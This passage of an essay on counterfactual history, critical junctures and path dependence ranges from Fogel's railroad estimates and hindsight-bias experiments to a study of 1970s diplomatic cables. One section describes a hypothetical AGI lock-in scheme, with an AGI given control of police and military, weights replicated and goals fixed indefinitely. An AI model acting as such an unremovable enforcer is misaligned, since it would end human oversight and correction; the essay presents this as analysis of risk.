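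In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel tested a claim many historians accepted, that railroads had been indispensable to the growth of the United States. He estimated what it would have cost to move the farm goods that Americans shipped in 1890 between the same places by wagon, river and canal. He added costs that freight rates leave out, such as cargo lost on the water and the extra stocks merchants would have needed while canals were frozen. The difference between this total and the actual cost is the "social saving" from railroads.

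The estimated loss from doing without railroads came to about 2.7 percent of the national product in 1890. In an economy growing at 4 percent a year, that is roughly eight months of growth, so this estimate suggests that railroads sped up growth slightly more than they transformed the economy. Fogel thought the method overstated the loss, since without railroads farmers would have shipped less over long distances and grown more near water. He also sketched about 5,000 miles of extra canals that could have replaced part of the rail network.

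Economists objected that Fogel's canal rates came from a world in which railroads carried most of the traffic, and that canals carrying all of it might have been congested and more expensive. The figure also covers only farm goods, not passengers, coal or manufactured products. Paul David argued that one year's freight savings leave out gains that build up over time, such as industries becoming more efficient as they grow. In 2016, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck used county-level data to study how railroads had changed each county's access to markets. They estimated that removing the railroads would have cut the value of farmland by 60 percent, which implies an annual loss of about 3.2 percent of national product. Fogel's figure has held up fairly well, at least for agriculture.

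The philosopher Jon Elster raised a deeper objection, which Fearon discusses. To judge whether someone would have invented the petrol engine sooner without railroads, we need a theory of how inventions come about. But a theory good enough for that might also show that railroads had to appear when they did, in which case imagining America without them makes no sense. The same problem arises for the transformer, because the better anyone can predict when a rival would have found it, the more inevitable Google's discovery may look.

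Fearon replies that inevitability doesn't matter here, because an event can be unavoidable and still be a cause of what came later. A failure of cotenability would damage the counterfactual, however. This happens if removing the railroads forces other changes that themselves affect growth. Fogel tried to include one such change by adding extra canals.

### Carr, Thompson and Evans against "what if"

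Many historians reject this exercise. E. H. Carr, a historian of the Soviet Union, called it a parlour game in *What Is History?* (1961). He observed that people liked to imagine Russia without the Bolshevik Revolution but seldom imagined England without the Norman Conquest. He thought this was because those who had lost by the revolution still wished it had not happened. Richard Evans made a similar complaint in *Altered Pasts* (2013) about British conservatives who imagined their country staying out of the First World War.

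The suspicion is often justified. In Lebow's example, people in London or New York usually count the Allied victory of 1918 as a good outcome because they compare it with German domination of Europe. The comparison is very different for Polish Jews, since Hitler would almost certainly not have come to power in a victorious Germany. But avoiding explicit counterfactuals does not remove the bias. Carr himself held that Stalin had hijacked the revolution, which implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without him. Readers can check an explicit counterfactual against the six criteria more easily than an implicit one.

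Evans also objected to long chains of speculation. If one event changes, so many others may change with it that nobody can say what the world would look like decades later. Niall Ferguson, probably the best-known defender of counterfactual history, suggested that if Britain had stood aside in 1914, even for a few weeks, Europe might have become something like today's European Union. Lebow, who also defends counterfactuals, calls this "outlandish" and lists what it requires. Germany would have had to defeat France, defeat Russia, organise the continent so that other nations benefited, have those nations accept its dominance, want no further conquests, and become liberal. If each of these six steps had an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole chain would have a 26 percent chance, and 80 percent is generous for several of them.

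The objection is right about long chains, which is a reason to keep them short. Ferguson instead proposed considering only alternatives that people at the time weighed and wrote down. This would help with a cabinet decision, where minutes may record the options. But it would exclude every accident, including the wrong turn in Sarajevo, and favour literate elites who felt safe enough to keep records.

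The third complaint is that counterfactuals neglect structure. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, dismissed them in 1978 as "unhistorical shit". Evans complained that they bring back a history of kings and generals, in which one man's death or change of mind redirects everything and economies and social classes are ignored. The minimal-rewrite rule does encourage this, because moving a bullet by an inch requires changing much less of the past than removing an economic system. Historians who follow the rule will therefore mostly test individuals and accidents.

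Counterfactuals can test structures as well. Fogel removed an entire industry. The political scientist John Mueller removed nuclear weapons from the Cold War and argued that the superpowers would have stayed at peace anyway, because they remembered the Second World War and were fairly content with what they had. Lebow calls this a "miracle" counterfactual, since removing the bomb would mean rewriting a century of science. He considers such cases useful for examining a theory, even though they could not easily have happened. A world in which graphics chips never became cheap would be a miracle counterfactual for AI. Imagining that world might still explain more about the progress after 2012 than imagining any change to one company's board.

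### What happens when experts do it

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who edited the volume with Belkin, also asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history had supposedly almost gone another way (*Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, 1998). They tended to reject a near miss if it undermined their preferred explanation of the past, a response he labelled "I was not almost wrong". They were more willing to accept a near miss that could rescue one of their failed forecasts, since it meant they had been almost right. Both tendencies were stronger in people who scored high on a measure of their need for simple, settled answers.

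Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (first printed in 2001), found the same resistance among experts who believed that general laws explain history. When these experts did grant that an event could have gone differently, they often added a second counterfactual that brought history back to its actual course. For example, someone might accept that the archduke could have survived, then insist that another crisis would have started the same war by 1916. That may be correct, but if someone argues this way every time, no near miss can count as evidence against their theory.

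The two researchers then tested whether closer attention to the alternatives would change experts' minds. They used the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They divided foreign policy experts into three groups:

| Group | What the experts received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions about how inevitable the outcome was | Least contingency |
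| 2 | The same questions, plus three points at which the crisis might have turned | More contingency |
| 3 | The same questions and turning points, plus three arguments for the plausibility of each | Most contingency |

Psychologists call this splitting of a general possibility into specific versions *unpacking*. The wording of the question also affected the experts' answers. The researchers asked them when some peaceful ending had become inevitable, and when every more violent ending had become impossible. These questions must have the same answer, because the crisis had to end one way or the other. Yet the experts judged a different outcome substantially more likely when asked about the violent endings.

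Unpacking may correct *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was, but it can also overcorrect. Suppose an expert puts the chance that the crisis would end in war at 10 percent. Asked separately about war after an air strike, after an invasion and after a clash at sea, the same expert might answer 7, 6 and 5 percent, which adds up to 18. The total is higher because the specific stories are easier to imagine, not because the expert has learned anything new about 1962. In an older experiment that Lebow describes, people who read possible life histories of patients after therapy rated those futures as more likely, even though the researchers had told them the stories were invented.

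Tetlock and Lebow found this drawback in their own experiments. The more effort experts put into exploring alternative worlds, the more likely they were to give too much probability to too many of them. The researchers recommend alternating between the two ways of asking. A cruder check is to add up the probabilities. If someone lists five ways the OpenAI crisis could have ended differently and gives each a 30 percent chance, the total is 150 percent. However plausible each story is, that total is impossible unless the endings overlap.

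### Scoring historians against unopened archives

None of these methods gives historians feedback, because nobody ever learns what would have happened if the archduke's driver had gone straight on. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock, 2025) proposes testing historians on a related skill that does allow feedback. This skill, called *retrodiction*, is predicting what unseen evidence about the past will show.

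They argue that historians already do this without admitting it. For instance, at least one historian concluded that Britain's unpaid First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, as Churchill and Roosevelt became close. He had no direct evidence, so his conclusion was in effect a prediction about what the records would show. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts remained a source of tension for decades.

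One of the four ways Gill and colleagues describe to make the practice explicit is to end an article with specific predictions and a level of confidence in each, as two political scientists did for the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War. A more demanding option is to publish the predictions as a report before visiting the archive, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Scholars can also search existing books for claims that new documents now confirm or refute, although authors often worded such claims too vaguely to score. Some of this is easy to schedule at the British National Archives, which releases many government files after twenty years.

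The fourth way is a tournament. The organisers collect recently released documents that the participants have not seen, explain the context, and ask participants to predict what the documents will show. They record each answer with its reasons and the participant's confidence, then score everyone on the same questions. The method is modelled on forecasting tournaments from the 1980s and 1990s, in which experts made nearly 30,000 predictions about world events. Those who relied on one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas showed modest foresight. We don't know whether the same holds for predictions about the past, but a tournament could test this. Historians who disagree could also settle beforehand which documents would support each side.

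A tournament cannot score a counterfactual directly, because there is no record of events that never happened. Gill and colleagues distinguish counterfactual reasoning, which is about hypothetical histories, from retrodiction, which is about the factual past.

Historians can still use archives to test the facts on which a counterfactual depends. After the missile crisis, many American officials and scholars believed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would not have sent missiles to Cuba if President Kennedy had shown more resolve earlier. In Lebow's account, this belief became conventional wisdom and influenced later policy, including the intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged under Mikhail Gorbachev suggested the opposite. Khrushchev had apparently sent the missiles in secret because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and expected the American navy to stop an open shipment.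 This evidence cannot show what would have happened if Kennedy had been tougher, but it undermined the belief about Khrushchev's motives that had made the counterfactual plausible.

The claim that Google could have led the chatbot market by releasing a product in 2019 depends on similar facts. Internal records might show whether a working product existed, who refused to release it and why. A historian could write down predictions about each before seeing the files. Even if every prediction were correct, the historian still wouldn't know how the public and Google's rivals would have responded. It is also unclear whether people who are good at predicting what documents contain are any better at judging what would have happened without an event, since no one can score those judgments.

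## Why choices in some periods have lasting effects

The same decision can shape an institution for decades or make little difference, depending on when leaders make it. Political scientists call the periods when decisions matter most *critical junctures*. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define one as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than before or afterwards to affect the outcome being studied. During this period, the usual economic, cultural and organisational constraints on powerful people loosen, so they have more options. When these constraints return, the option they chose becomes hard to abandon. This is an example of *path dependence*, a process in which early steps make some later outcomes more likely and others harder to reach.

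A critical juncture has to be short only in comparison with the period that follows it. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later. A period can also be critical for one institution and not for another. For example, the five days when Sam Altman was out as OpenAI's chief executive may have been critical for who controlled the company, but not for how any government regulated AI.

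Capoccia and Kelemen's model case is the historian Henry Turner's account of Germany in the thirty days before Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. Turner thought a return to full democracy was by then out of reach, but a military government was still possible. Barely a dozen men made the decisions that mattered. Turner concluded from the documents that they could have chosen differently, and the regime that resulted from their choices lasted twelve years.

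### Scoring a critical juncture

Capoccia and Kelemen measure how critical a period was with two quantities. The *probability jump* is how far the probability of the outcome rose from its lowest point just before or during the period, with extra credit if it ended close to 1. *Temporal leverage* is how long the effects lasted compared with the period itself. They combine the two in one score:

score = (P_after − P_low) ÷ (1 − ln P_after) × ln(T_after ÷ T_juncture)

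The logarithm of the time ratio stops events in the distant past from scoring highest merely because they are old.

Suppose several governments spend six months negotiating over an agency to inspect large training runs, and the outcome we care about is whether the agency is operating ten years later. The probability that it will be is 0.2 at the worst point in the talks and 0.8 after the signing. The correction for certainty reduces this jump of 0.6 to 0.49. The effects last twenty times as long as the talks, so we multiply 0.49 by ln 20, which is about 3.0, to get a score of 1.47. The table compares this with slower talks and with a court case late in the decade that removes a small remaining threat to the agency.

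| Invented case | Probability | Length of period | Time to outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of talks | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.5 years | 10 years | 1.47 |
| The same talks, drawn out | 0.2 to 0.8 | 5 years | 10 years | 0.34 |
| A late court case | 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.25 years | 1 year | 0.07 |

Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate scores, since the probabilities would be guesses. They use the formula to make explicit what historians are already arguing about. One weakness for this subject is that the jump compares probabilities at two times, not with and without a choice. Historians who rely on it could therefore credit the negotiators with a rise that good news elsewhere would have produced anyway.

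They avoid this mistake in their comparison of two steps by which the European Union acquired something like a constitution. One was Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. The article gave the Court a steady flow of cases and national judges an ally in their domestic disputes, so both had reasons to keep using it. The other step was a pair of rulings in 1963 and 1964, which established that individuals can rely on European law in national courts and that it overrides national law. The rulings were necessary, but Capoccia and Kelemen rate them as much less critical than Article 177 because the Court always had a motive to make them and would have had plenty of later chances.

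### Increasing returns

Path dependence needs a mechanism that keeps people on the path. The best-studied one is *increasing returns*, where each person who chooses an option makes it more attractive to the next. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead through chance events, such as a dog running into the road, everyone else has a strong reason to use that side too.

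Arthur's 1989 model of competing technologies shows when the outcome becomes fixed. Suppose two kinds of buyer, equally common, arrive in random order. One kind gets a value of 10 from technology A and 8 from B, and the other kind gets the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.2 to its value, perhaps because more people can repair it. While the two technologies are close, everyone buys their own favourite, so the lead shifts at random by one with each purchase. But once A is 11 buyers ahead, its extra value of 2.2 outweighs the other kind's preference for B, and everyone buys A from then on. On average, it takes 121 buyers for one technology or the other to get that far ahead. A few extra buyers who preferred B could have changed the winner before that point, but after it they would buy A too.

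A *Pólya urn* shows the same thing more gradually. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The table gives red's share of the urn in five runs, using the digits of pi after the decimal point in place of random draws. Each successive pair of digits is read as a percentage, and the draw is red if that percentage is below red's current share. Each run uses the next hundred digits.

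| Run | After 5 draws | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 2 | 29% | 17% | 14% | 15% |
| 3 | 57% | 50% | 59% | 62% |
| 4 | 29% | 42% | 50% | 42% |
| 5 | 86% | 92% | 95% | 94% |

All five urns started identical. The first ten draws moved red's share by 18 percentage points on average, and the last ten moved it by less than 3. The first draw always moves the share by 17 points, while the hundredth can move it by at most 1. Before the first draw, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After fifty draws, the standard deviation of the remaining movement is only 3 to 7 points, depending on the run. In run 4, however, the share was still wandering between the fifth draw and the twentieth, so the early period can last longer than an observer expects.

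Capoccia and Kelemen think both models are a poor guide to politics because neither includes powerful actors. Their example is which side of the road people keep to. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and other countries. So in many countries a few rulers settled the matter. The same caution applies to AI, where a handful of companies and governments can greatly change the odds at once.

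### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of increasing returns. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He thought this cycle had, by the 1890s, locked in a layout that suited early typewriters, whose type bars jammed. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

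Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They argued that the Navy experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in them. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did no better than typists who got the same amount of extra practice on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that there was no good evidence that a much better keyboard existed. If one had, a company that stood to profit could have paid for the retraining.

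Their criticism seriously weakens QWERTY as an example of a harmful mistake. It does much less to weaken the idea that early choices persist, since people still type on the layout of the 1870s. If the alternatives were about equally good, the early choice strongly affected which keyboard people use but had almost no effect on how fast they type. Even if an early choice in AI will last, it takes separate evidence to show that a different choice would have been much better or worse.

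### What has to be true beforehand

In *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009), the political scientist Hillel Soifer distinguishes *permissive conditions*, which loosen the usual constraints, from *productive conditions*, which determine what people do with the resulting freedom. In Germany, the breakdown of parliamentary government was the permissive condition, and the bargaining among a dozen men was the productive one. Without the breakdown, similar bargaining would have had much smaller consequences. Soifer adds that something must reinforce the result after the period ends, or the countries that diverged may become similar again.

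Dan Slater and Erica Simmons pointed out that countries also enter the same crisis in different conditions. They use the term *critical antecedent* for an existing difference that combines with the events of the crisis. The best-known case is the Black Death, which killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. Labour became scarce everywhere and wages rose. Serfdom grew stronger in eastern Europe, where lords used their power to hold wages down, while feudalism weakened in the west, where lords did not. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this history to argue that a large shock can magnify small differences between institutions.

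Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, apply the argument to AI. They expect countries' institutions to diverge unusually far, partly because the technology changes faster than laws do and affects many industries in different ways. Access is also very unequal, with the United States and China holding over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance while 2.2 billion people are not online. Their most original point is that governments disagree about what AI is, whereas nearly all of them agreed in 2020 that COVID-19 was an infectious disease. Some see AI as a route to industrialisation, some as a source of catastrophic risk and others mainly as a threat to jobs, and each builds institutions to match. Nagar and Eaves conclude that divergence will be greater the faster AI improves and the more concentrated it stays. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*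 (2026) contains a similar warning, based on the income gap that opened between countries during the nineteenth century.

This account plausibly explains why existing institutions matter, and it suggests that some of the best opportunities come before the shock. But it is too broad to identify a decisive moment. "AI" has no end date and affects hundreds of institutions, so under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition an analyst still has to specify which institution, which outcome and which months they mean.

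Antecedents also leave a lot undecided. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, a later survey of the field, describes Thomas Ertman's study of Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Demand for parliamentary reform had risen and fallen since the middle of the eighteenth century without producing it. Ertman attributes much of the timing to choices by a few politicians, especially Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Sometimes choices produce a result that the people making them did not want. In Stathis Kalyvas's account, the Catholic Church and conservative politicians both opposed the creation of Catholic parties in the late nineteenth century, but their manoeuvres against anticlerical liberals led to the creation of such parties. An actor in a critical juncture may therefore have great influence over whether things change but very little over what form the change takes.

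### Signs to look for in advance

These theories imply that a few conditions should be visible before a lasting choice:

| Sign | What an observer could check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A normally strong institution has lost its grip | Leaders suspend rules they usually follow, or people disagree about who is in charge | Where rules are always weak, the next choice won't last either |
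| Several options are live | Drafts, minutes or offers show that people with power are seriously considering different courses | The options may be bluffs, or may all lead to the same place |
| Someone is about to make a commitment that is hard to reverse | Other people will soon invest, retrain, move or build because of it | Commitments often look more permanent than they are |

Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whose work Capoccia summarises, argue that people invest in an institution, and so make it hard to replace, only if they expect it to survive. Where governments often overturn or ignore formal rules, a struggle over new ones may be dramatic, but another will probably follow soon. A new international body for AI would be similarly easy to replace if nobody expected it to last.

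All three signs appeared at OpenAI in November 2023. The board's authority was in doubt, and the possible outcomes included a new chief executive, a merger with Anthropic and Altman's return. Most of the staff were threatening to leave, and their departure would have been very hard to undo. By that weekend, an observer could have called it a critical juncture for the company without knowing how it would end.

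The same observer would have missed Article 177. The negotiations over the Treaty of Rome were obviously important, but nothing drew attention to one procedural clause suggested by a customs official. So the signs are more useful for identifying important periods than for identifying which decision within them will matter most.

### Crises that changed nothing

There is also a risk of false alarms, which the usual way of studying critical junctures makes easy to miss. Historians tend to start from a big change and look back for its origin. Suppose forty crises show all three signs and eight lead to lasting change. A historian who studies only those eight will find the signs every time and may conclude that they predict lasting change very well, even though only one in five of the crises with those signs led to it.

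Capoccia and Kelemen's remedy is to include *near misses*, in which people seriously considered a change and narrowly rejected it. Capoccia's earlier work on Europe between the world wars, for example, compared democracies that collapsed with others that survived similar crises. The score uses the lowest probability during the period so that it captures near misses too. If a government nearly abolishes an agency and then keeps it, the agency's chance of survival might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and return to 0.9. Measured from the low point, that is a jump of 0.6, which a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

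*Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, a volume edited by David Collier and Gerardo Munck, instead defines a juncture as critical only if it left an identifiable legacy. This prevents historians from tracing every change back endlessly through earlier crises. But under this definition, nobody could identify a critical juncture while it was happening, so Capoccia and Kelemen's definition is more useful for forecasting.

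Another objection is that paths may be less sticky than the theory assumes. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, describes an argument by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson. If a country has an 80 percent chance of staying on its path at each of three steps, and the steps are independent, it has only about a 50 percent chance of staying on it throughout (0.8³ = 0.51). At 70 percent a step, the chance is about a third. Dunning notes that the objection may not apply to processes like the urn, in which early draws shift the odds of later ones. Its force for a particular institution therefore depends on whether each year on the path makes the institution more likely to stay on it the next year. For many institutions this isn't the case, and many others change gradually without any crisis.

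### How AI could make choices last longer

Until now, rulers have died and their successors have wanted different things. Some researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these limits and produce *lock-in*, a state that is very hard or impossible to leave. "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines the start of lock-in as the point when an observer who had been uncertain how some feature of the world would turn out in the long run would see far fewer possibilities left.

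The philosopher William MacAskill retells their main mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one government or alliance dominates the world and wants a constitution to last indefinitely. It could proceed as follows:

- Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
- Give that AGI control over the police and the military, which by then consist largely of AI systems and robots.
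- Store copies of its weights in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
- Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival countries could do something similar with a treaty if each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to trust them.

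He adds other ways values might outlast a generation. Rulers might live indefinitely or copy themselves. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo and the army with copies of his own mind. People might also design their successors, including AI systems that sincerely approve of the regime, so a dictator would need no secret police. Meanwhile, the usual causes of upheaval might become rarer. There would be fewer surprising inventions once people had made most of the possible ones. Foreign rivals would not exist if one power dominated, and they could not win a war if defence became much easier than attack.

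None of this needs to be in place at the start. Suppose a world government can secure itself for ten years, then uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It would escape Lieberson's objection because the risk of losing power falls quickly enough over time. With a constant 20 percent risk in each period, a regime has an 11 percent chance of surviving ten periods and practically no chance of lasting forever. If the risk starts at 20 percent but halves every period, the chance of never losing power is about 65 percent. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

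MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how good the future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. In an online summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he gave a more than one-in-three chance that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress, would begin within ten years.

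### Doubts about permanent lock-in

Many people expect such effects to fade over time, as nearly everything in history has. MacAskill replies by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that this one will. His historical evidence is mixed. Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but her attempt barely outlived her, and Elizabeth I was soon executing Catholics to entrench Protestantism. The crusade against the Cathars in southern France, however, helped to eliminate their religion across Europe by 1350. Rulers do try to make their choices permanent, but we can only guess how often better tools would let them succeed.

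The enforcement scheme also depends on getting the AGI's goals right. If the developers make a subtle mistake, the stored original will contain it too, so later checks against that original won't catch it. The scheme might then lock in something nobody chose. Even an AGI with the intended goals would have to apply its constitution to situations its designers never imagined, and two reasonable readings could lead to very different societies. A reader of MacAskill's summary also doubted that one culture could stay uniform across many star systems when messages between them take years. Identical AI enforcers might need little contact to stay uniform, but they would be learning from different surroundings.

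Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed lock-in as a weak point of that argument and called his main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

People can't always tell in advance whether a lasting choice will do good or harm. MacAskill accepts that an effect gives people a reason to act only if it is predictable as well as persistent. He suggests that the founders of the United States might pass this test if the country leads in AI and builds their liberal ideas into institutions that AGI enforces. The customs official who proposed Article 177 would fail it, because the governments that adopted his lasting clause had no idea what it would do.

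## Whether people can recognise historic events as they happen

In the 1960s the philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even someone with perfect knowledge of the present could not see the full historical significance of events as they happen. This limit also applied to the governments that agreed to Article 177.

Danto imagined an *ideal chronicler* who knows of every event the moment it happens, including events in other people's minds, and writes each one down at once. In 1618 the chronicler could have recorded that rebels in Prague threw several officials out of a castle window, but not that "the Thirty Years War began in 1618", because nobody knew how long the fighting would last. *What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, repeats his example of Isaac Newton's birth, which the chronicler could have recorded only as the birth of a baby. Danto used the term *narrative sentence* for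 a description of one event that refers to later ones. Historians use such sentences constantly, so even a complete record of the present would not be a history of it.

The storming of the Bastille, a Paris fortress, on 14 July 1789 is a harder case. To explain its full significance that evening, the chronicler would have had to predict the French Revolution and how it would change ideas about who may rightfully rule. Yet within days people were describing the attack as a legitimate act of popular revolution, so some of its importance was already visible. People also called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic at the time, and still do.

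*What did Danto show?* accepts Danto's argument but considers it negligible in practice, since everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. The paper also distinguishes two reasons for waiting. The later events may not have happened yet, or people may lack the idea they need to understand what is in front of them. For example, in 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and did not notice the scored rocks and moraines (heaps of debris) that a glacier had left. He later wrote that the evidence was as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house.

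Danto's argument rules out certainty about an event's significance, but not good guesses. Someone in 1618 could have estimated the odds of a long war. To call an event historic is to forecast what later historians will think of it, and researchers can check how often such forecasts come true.

### Two million diplomatic cables

Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) describes how the historian Matthew Connelly, the social scientist Duncan Watts and their colleagues checked whether people can recognise historic events as they happen. They studied 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies sent between 1973 and 1979. Most were about routine business, such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them (0.09 percent) for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record. The researchers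 treated this choice as the later judgement of history.

The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time by combining 22 kinds of label that its author could attach. These included the secrecy classification and a codeword, "Cherokee", for messages that needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. The researchers chose each label's weight after reading hundreds of cables.

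Eight of the ten cables with the highest scores were about events that historians still consider important, such as the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. Across the whole collection, however, the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones to enter the official record.

The team then built a machine-learning model as a rough version of the ideal chronicler, using the text of the cables as well as the labels. They trained it on cables from 1973–78 to recognise the kinds that historians later selected, and tested it on cables from 1979. Historians had selected 168 of the 321,654 cables in the test set, or about one in 1,915. Each method flagged the cables that scored above a cut-off, which the researchers set where that method did best.

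| 1979 cables | Importance score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged cables that historians selected | 17 | 27 |
| Precision (share of flagged cables that historians selected) | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall (share of the 168 selected cables that the method flagged) | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| Precision compared with random choice | 42 times | 258 times |

Both methods did far better than chance, since 770 cables picked at random would have included an average of 0.4 selected ones. Each method still missed most of the selected cables. Only three were found by both, so someone who used both methods would have found 41 of the 168.

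The importance score mainly produced false alarms. The 25 unselected cables it ranked highest were nearly all secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Connelly told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". The model gave more weight to subject matter. It ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03 percent, although the cable's author had not marked it as urgent or restricted who could read it.

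The researchers read all 200 cables the model had flagged and found that 83 of the 173 false alarms dealt with the same subjects as its correct choices. If those count as correct, the model's precision rises to 55 percent. The model was therefore much better at recognising important subjects than at picking the documents historians would use.

Much of the difficulty comes from how rare important cables are. When the researchers mixed the selected cables with an equal number of others, the importance score achieved 0.86 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. When they included all the cables, its result fell to 0.05. The diplomats' labels were the same in both tests, but the second included far more unimportant cables that could be mistaken for important ones.

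The model works better at the less ambitious task of narrowing down what a historian has to read. When the researchers tuned it to miss as few selected cables as possible, it discarded 96 percent of all cables and kept 80 percent of the selected ones. At that rate, a historian of 1979 would have to read about 12,900 cables to find roughly 134 of the 168 selected ones.

### The cable about hiring gay people

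Among the cables that historians selected, the one with the model's second-lowest score came from a review of a State Department policy against hiring gay people. The department had already dismissed 600 people on "morals charges" by the end of 1950, according to ADST's *The Lavender Scare* (2015), which draws on interviews and memoirs of former officials. In 1973 a federal judge ruled that sexual orientation alone could not justify dismissing someone from a federal job.

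The cable was short, unclassified and marked as administrative, and it was the only one of its kind in the official volumes for 1973–79. The model sorted the cables' words into 500 topics, and "homosexuality" did not rank high in any of them. Because the model learned from historians' other selections, it had almost no evidence that this subject would matter. Scholars now see the cable as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

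The cable may not have changed the policy, however. In 1975 the Civil Service Commission issued guidelines against refusing people federal jobs solely because they were gay. TIME's *How Gay Is Gay?*, published later in the decade, noted that the guidelines did not cover some departments. By then the Foreign Service had officially ended discrimination anyway, while the FBI and CIA were still "holding out". The State Department therefore seems to have had a choice, and its review may have been pivotal for its own staff. But the review could probably have reached the same result without the cable. Historians may have chosen the cable because it documents the change well.

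The same caution applies to all 1,723. Official historians choose documents that represent and explain policy, not necessarily those about the events with the largest effects. They can't have read every cable, and when dozens covered one negotiation, they may have needed only a few. The sociologist Emily Erikson, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the selection depended on the subjective judgement of a few historians.

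Cables also don't match events one to one, since one treaty could produce hundreds of cables and one cable could mention several events. The importance score only estimates what diplomats thought was important, because a message can be secret to avoid embarrassing someone rather than because it matters. The model also learned from choices that historians made decades later, which nobody could have seen in 1979. The percentages therefore measure how well people and a program anticipated one archive's editors. They are weaker evidence about how well anyone can spot a pivotal event, although that probably isn't much easier.

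### Why the past looks more predictable than it was

Asking people after a historic event whether they saw it coming would produce unreliable answers, because knowing what happened changes what people think they knew. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, reports the experiments that made this hindsight bias famous.

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The British had more experience of fighting on plains, while the Gurkhas were few but knew the mountains. Some students got only the passage. The rest were split into four groups, and each group also got a final sentence presenting a different ending as the true one, so three groups received a false ending. All the students then judged how likely each of the four endings had been, given the passage.

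| Ending | Average probability from students told no ending | Average from students told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the right-hand column add up to 171 percent, even though only one of the endings could have happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several passages, and the reported ending seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 points. Students also reinterpreted the evidence. Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

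Some of this could be sensible learning, since people can learn something about two armies from the result of a war. So in a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely on average. In a third, students guessed the answers of others who had not known the ending, and rated it 8.7 points more likely.

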